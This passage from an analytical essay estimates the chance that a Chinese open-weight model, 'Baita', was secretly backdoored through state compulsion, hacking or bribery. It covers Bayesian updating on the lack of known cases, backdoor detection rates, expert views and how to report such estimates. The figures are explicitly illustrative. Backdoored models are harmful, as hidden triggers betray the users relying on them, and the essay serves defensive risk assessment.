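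This is a sound objection to treating 1/c as a limit on the law's total effect. But the agencies were getting help from companies long before 2017, so they probably already expected compliance, and no published data show that they asked for more afterwards. An analyst who thinks the law made them bolder should raise the first factor explicitly and explain the size of the increase.

### Hacking and bribery

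The 0.18 percent estimate is the relevant one for the legislator, but the hospital also needs to include ways of altering the model without the company's cooperation. Suppose an agency that wants the model altered tries to hack Baita 20 percent of the time, changes the weights unnoticed in 30 percent of those attempts, and produces a change that works and survives in half of those cases. With a 0.02 probability that an agency wants the model altered in the first place, this adds 0.06 percentage points.

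Suppose also that the agency tries to bribe an engineer without management's knowledge 10 percent of the time, and that 40 percent of these attempts lead to an altered model. If half of those changes work and survive, bribery adds 0.04 percentage points, bringing the hospital's total to 0.28 percent.

Adding the terms is correct if the agency picks a single method. If it might try more than one on the same model, the sum slightly overstates the total, because any model altered in two ways is counted twice. Baita might also tamper for its own profit, as Pinduoduo allegedly did with its shopping app, and that would need a separate term.

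The statute affects only the part of the total that depends on Baita's compliance. Raising compliance to 0.95 increases the hospital's total from 0.28 to 0.385 percent, or by a factor of 1.4.

Hackers from other countries could alter Baita's weights too, and Chinese hackers could alter an American developer's. A hospital choosing between Baita and an American company should compare the total probability of tampering at each, because the American company's isn't zero. If hackers are equally likely to succeed at both companies, the risk of hacking gives the hospital no reason to prefer either.

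### Checking the steps against the record

We can combine the two methods by calculating the chance of no known cases under each product. With n = 200 and d = 0.1, that chance is about 95 percent if the rate of tampering is 0.28 percent, and 16 percent if the rate is 9.1 percent, the table's high end. The absence of known cases is therefore about six times as likely under the lower rate, which is a moderate reason to doubt the higher one.

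The result again depends on d. If d = 1, the high rate would almost certainly have produced public cases, so the record would rule it out. If d = 0.01, the chance of no known cases is 83 percent at the high rate and 99 percent at the lower one, so the record does little to distinguish them. Better backdoor detection would therefore make the existing record more informative, even without new model releases.

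### How the numbers can mislead

The 0.285 percent figure is a product of invented numbers, and its three digits make it look like a measurement although no data support them. Analysts should round such results heavily and give the range first. They should also avoid adding many steps, because each new factor below 1 lowers the product, and an analyst who forgets to make later factors conditional on the earlier ones can get almost any small number.

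Someone who calls the risk "serious" because of Article 7, without giving a number, is also making assumptions about the agency's interest, its choice of method and Baita's response, but readers can't see those assumptions.

An average rate may not fit any particular model. At a rate of 0.28 percent, 200 releases would contain 0.56 tampered models on average. If agencies targeted only the four most widely used coding models, the same average would mean a 14 percent chance of tampering for each of those and no chance for the other 196. An analyst should raise the first factor for a model that many foreign programmers use, although researchers also examine such models more closely, which makes tampering riskier for the agency.

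The risk also depends on who uses the model. A backdoor that activates only for a defence contractor would not affect the Ohio hospital, so the hospital's risk is the chance that the model has been tampered with multiplied by the chance that the tampering would affect a hospital. A defence contractor may face a much higher risk from the same model.

Every kind of sabotage has a first case, and an analyst who relies on precedent will miss it. This is a good argument against estimating the risk as zero. Another is that setting p to zero in the audit formula makes the result zero whatever the auditor finds. The step-by-step method doesn't need a precedent, though its inputs are less reliable without one.

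A first case could also change the estimate for every other Chinese model. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the Chinese state has a tampering programme, and that such a programme would reach 5 percent of models. The estimate for any one model is then 0.5 percent. Proof that the MSS had ordered one developer to plant a backdoor would establish that the programme exists and raise the estimate for other models to about 5 percent. If a freelance criminal had altered the model instead, the estimate for state tampering would hardly change.

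### Published estimates

A brief search for expert forecasts and prediction markets found no published probability that a Chinese open-weight model contains deliberate tampering. Several people have published judgements without numbers, but these are hard to compare with the calculated figures.

*The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) warns companies that running a Chinese model on their own machines doesn't make it safe, because a model that works as an agent has access to tools. Kaplan found no public evidence that a state had given AI laboratories a ready-made backdoor, and offers no probability. Shopifreaks reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Rest of World that developers can train censorship out of Chinese models, and that labels on products built with them would manage the risk without a ban. He seems to consider the risk manageable, but a person could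 hold that view whether they put the probability of tampering at 0.01 percent or 2 percent.

CrowdStrike called sabotage an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, and the researchers who spoke to TechCrunch took a similar view of Qwen's attempted upload. Both judgements are about models that someone had already seen behave oddly. The hospital wants to know the probability of tampering in a model that has shown no odd behaviour, which is presumably lower.

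We can't infer a probability of tampering from government bans either. Bot Mutiny reports that in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. If replacing a model costs an agency $1 million and a successful backdoor would cost it $1 billion, replacement is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 0.1 percent. Officials could therefore support a ban even if they thought tampering very unlikely. They could also support one solely because they were worried about user data, not the weights.

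### How to report an estimate

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who have seen no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients took part and for how long. An estimate of the probability of model tampering should answer the same questions. The table applies them to Baita, using the illustrative figures.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
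| Event | Who alters what, and which cases count | Anyone working for a Chinese agency secretly alters Baita's weights before release; openly required censorship doesn't count |
| Period | The releases and dates covered | One model, from the start of training to publication; public record checked to December 2026 |
| Range | Low, central and high values | 0.01% to 3%, with a central value of 0.3%, varying only the agency's interest |
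| Assumptions | Values of n and d, each step, and what is independent | 200 independent releases, d = 0.1, central values for the other steps |
| Evidence that would change it | What would raise or lower it, and by how much | A clean audit with d = 0.9 would divide it by about ten |

The range in the example would be much wider if all the steps varied, so the report has to state which steps were varied. It should also give separate figures for tampering of any kind and for compelled tampering, since a reader interested in Chinese law could easily mistake the first for the second.

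Analysts should write the last row before new evidence arrives. Otherwise they may treat a suspicious result as proof of sabotage and a clean one as proof that the saboteurs are skilled. For Baita, a leaked MSS request for a backdoor would sharply raise the first factor, even if the request had gone to another developer. A new law that only repeated the duty to cooperate would raise it only slightly. A retraining experiment on Qwen3-Coder could remove the model's political training. If the extra flaws for American contractors then disappeared, accident would become the more likely explanation. If the flaws remained and followed a pattern that an attacker could exploit, the analyst would have to reconsider whether the number of known cases was still zero.
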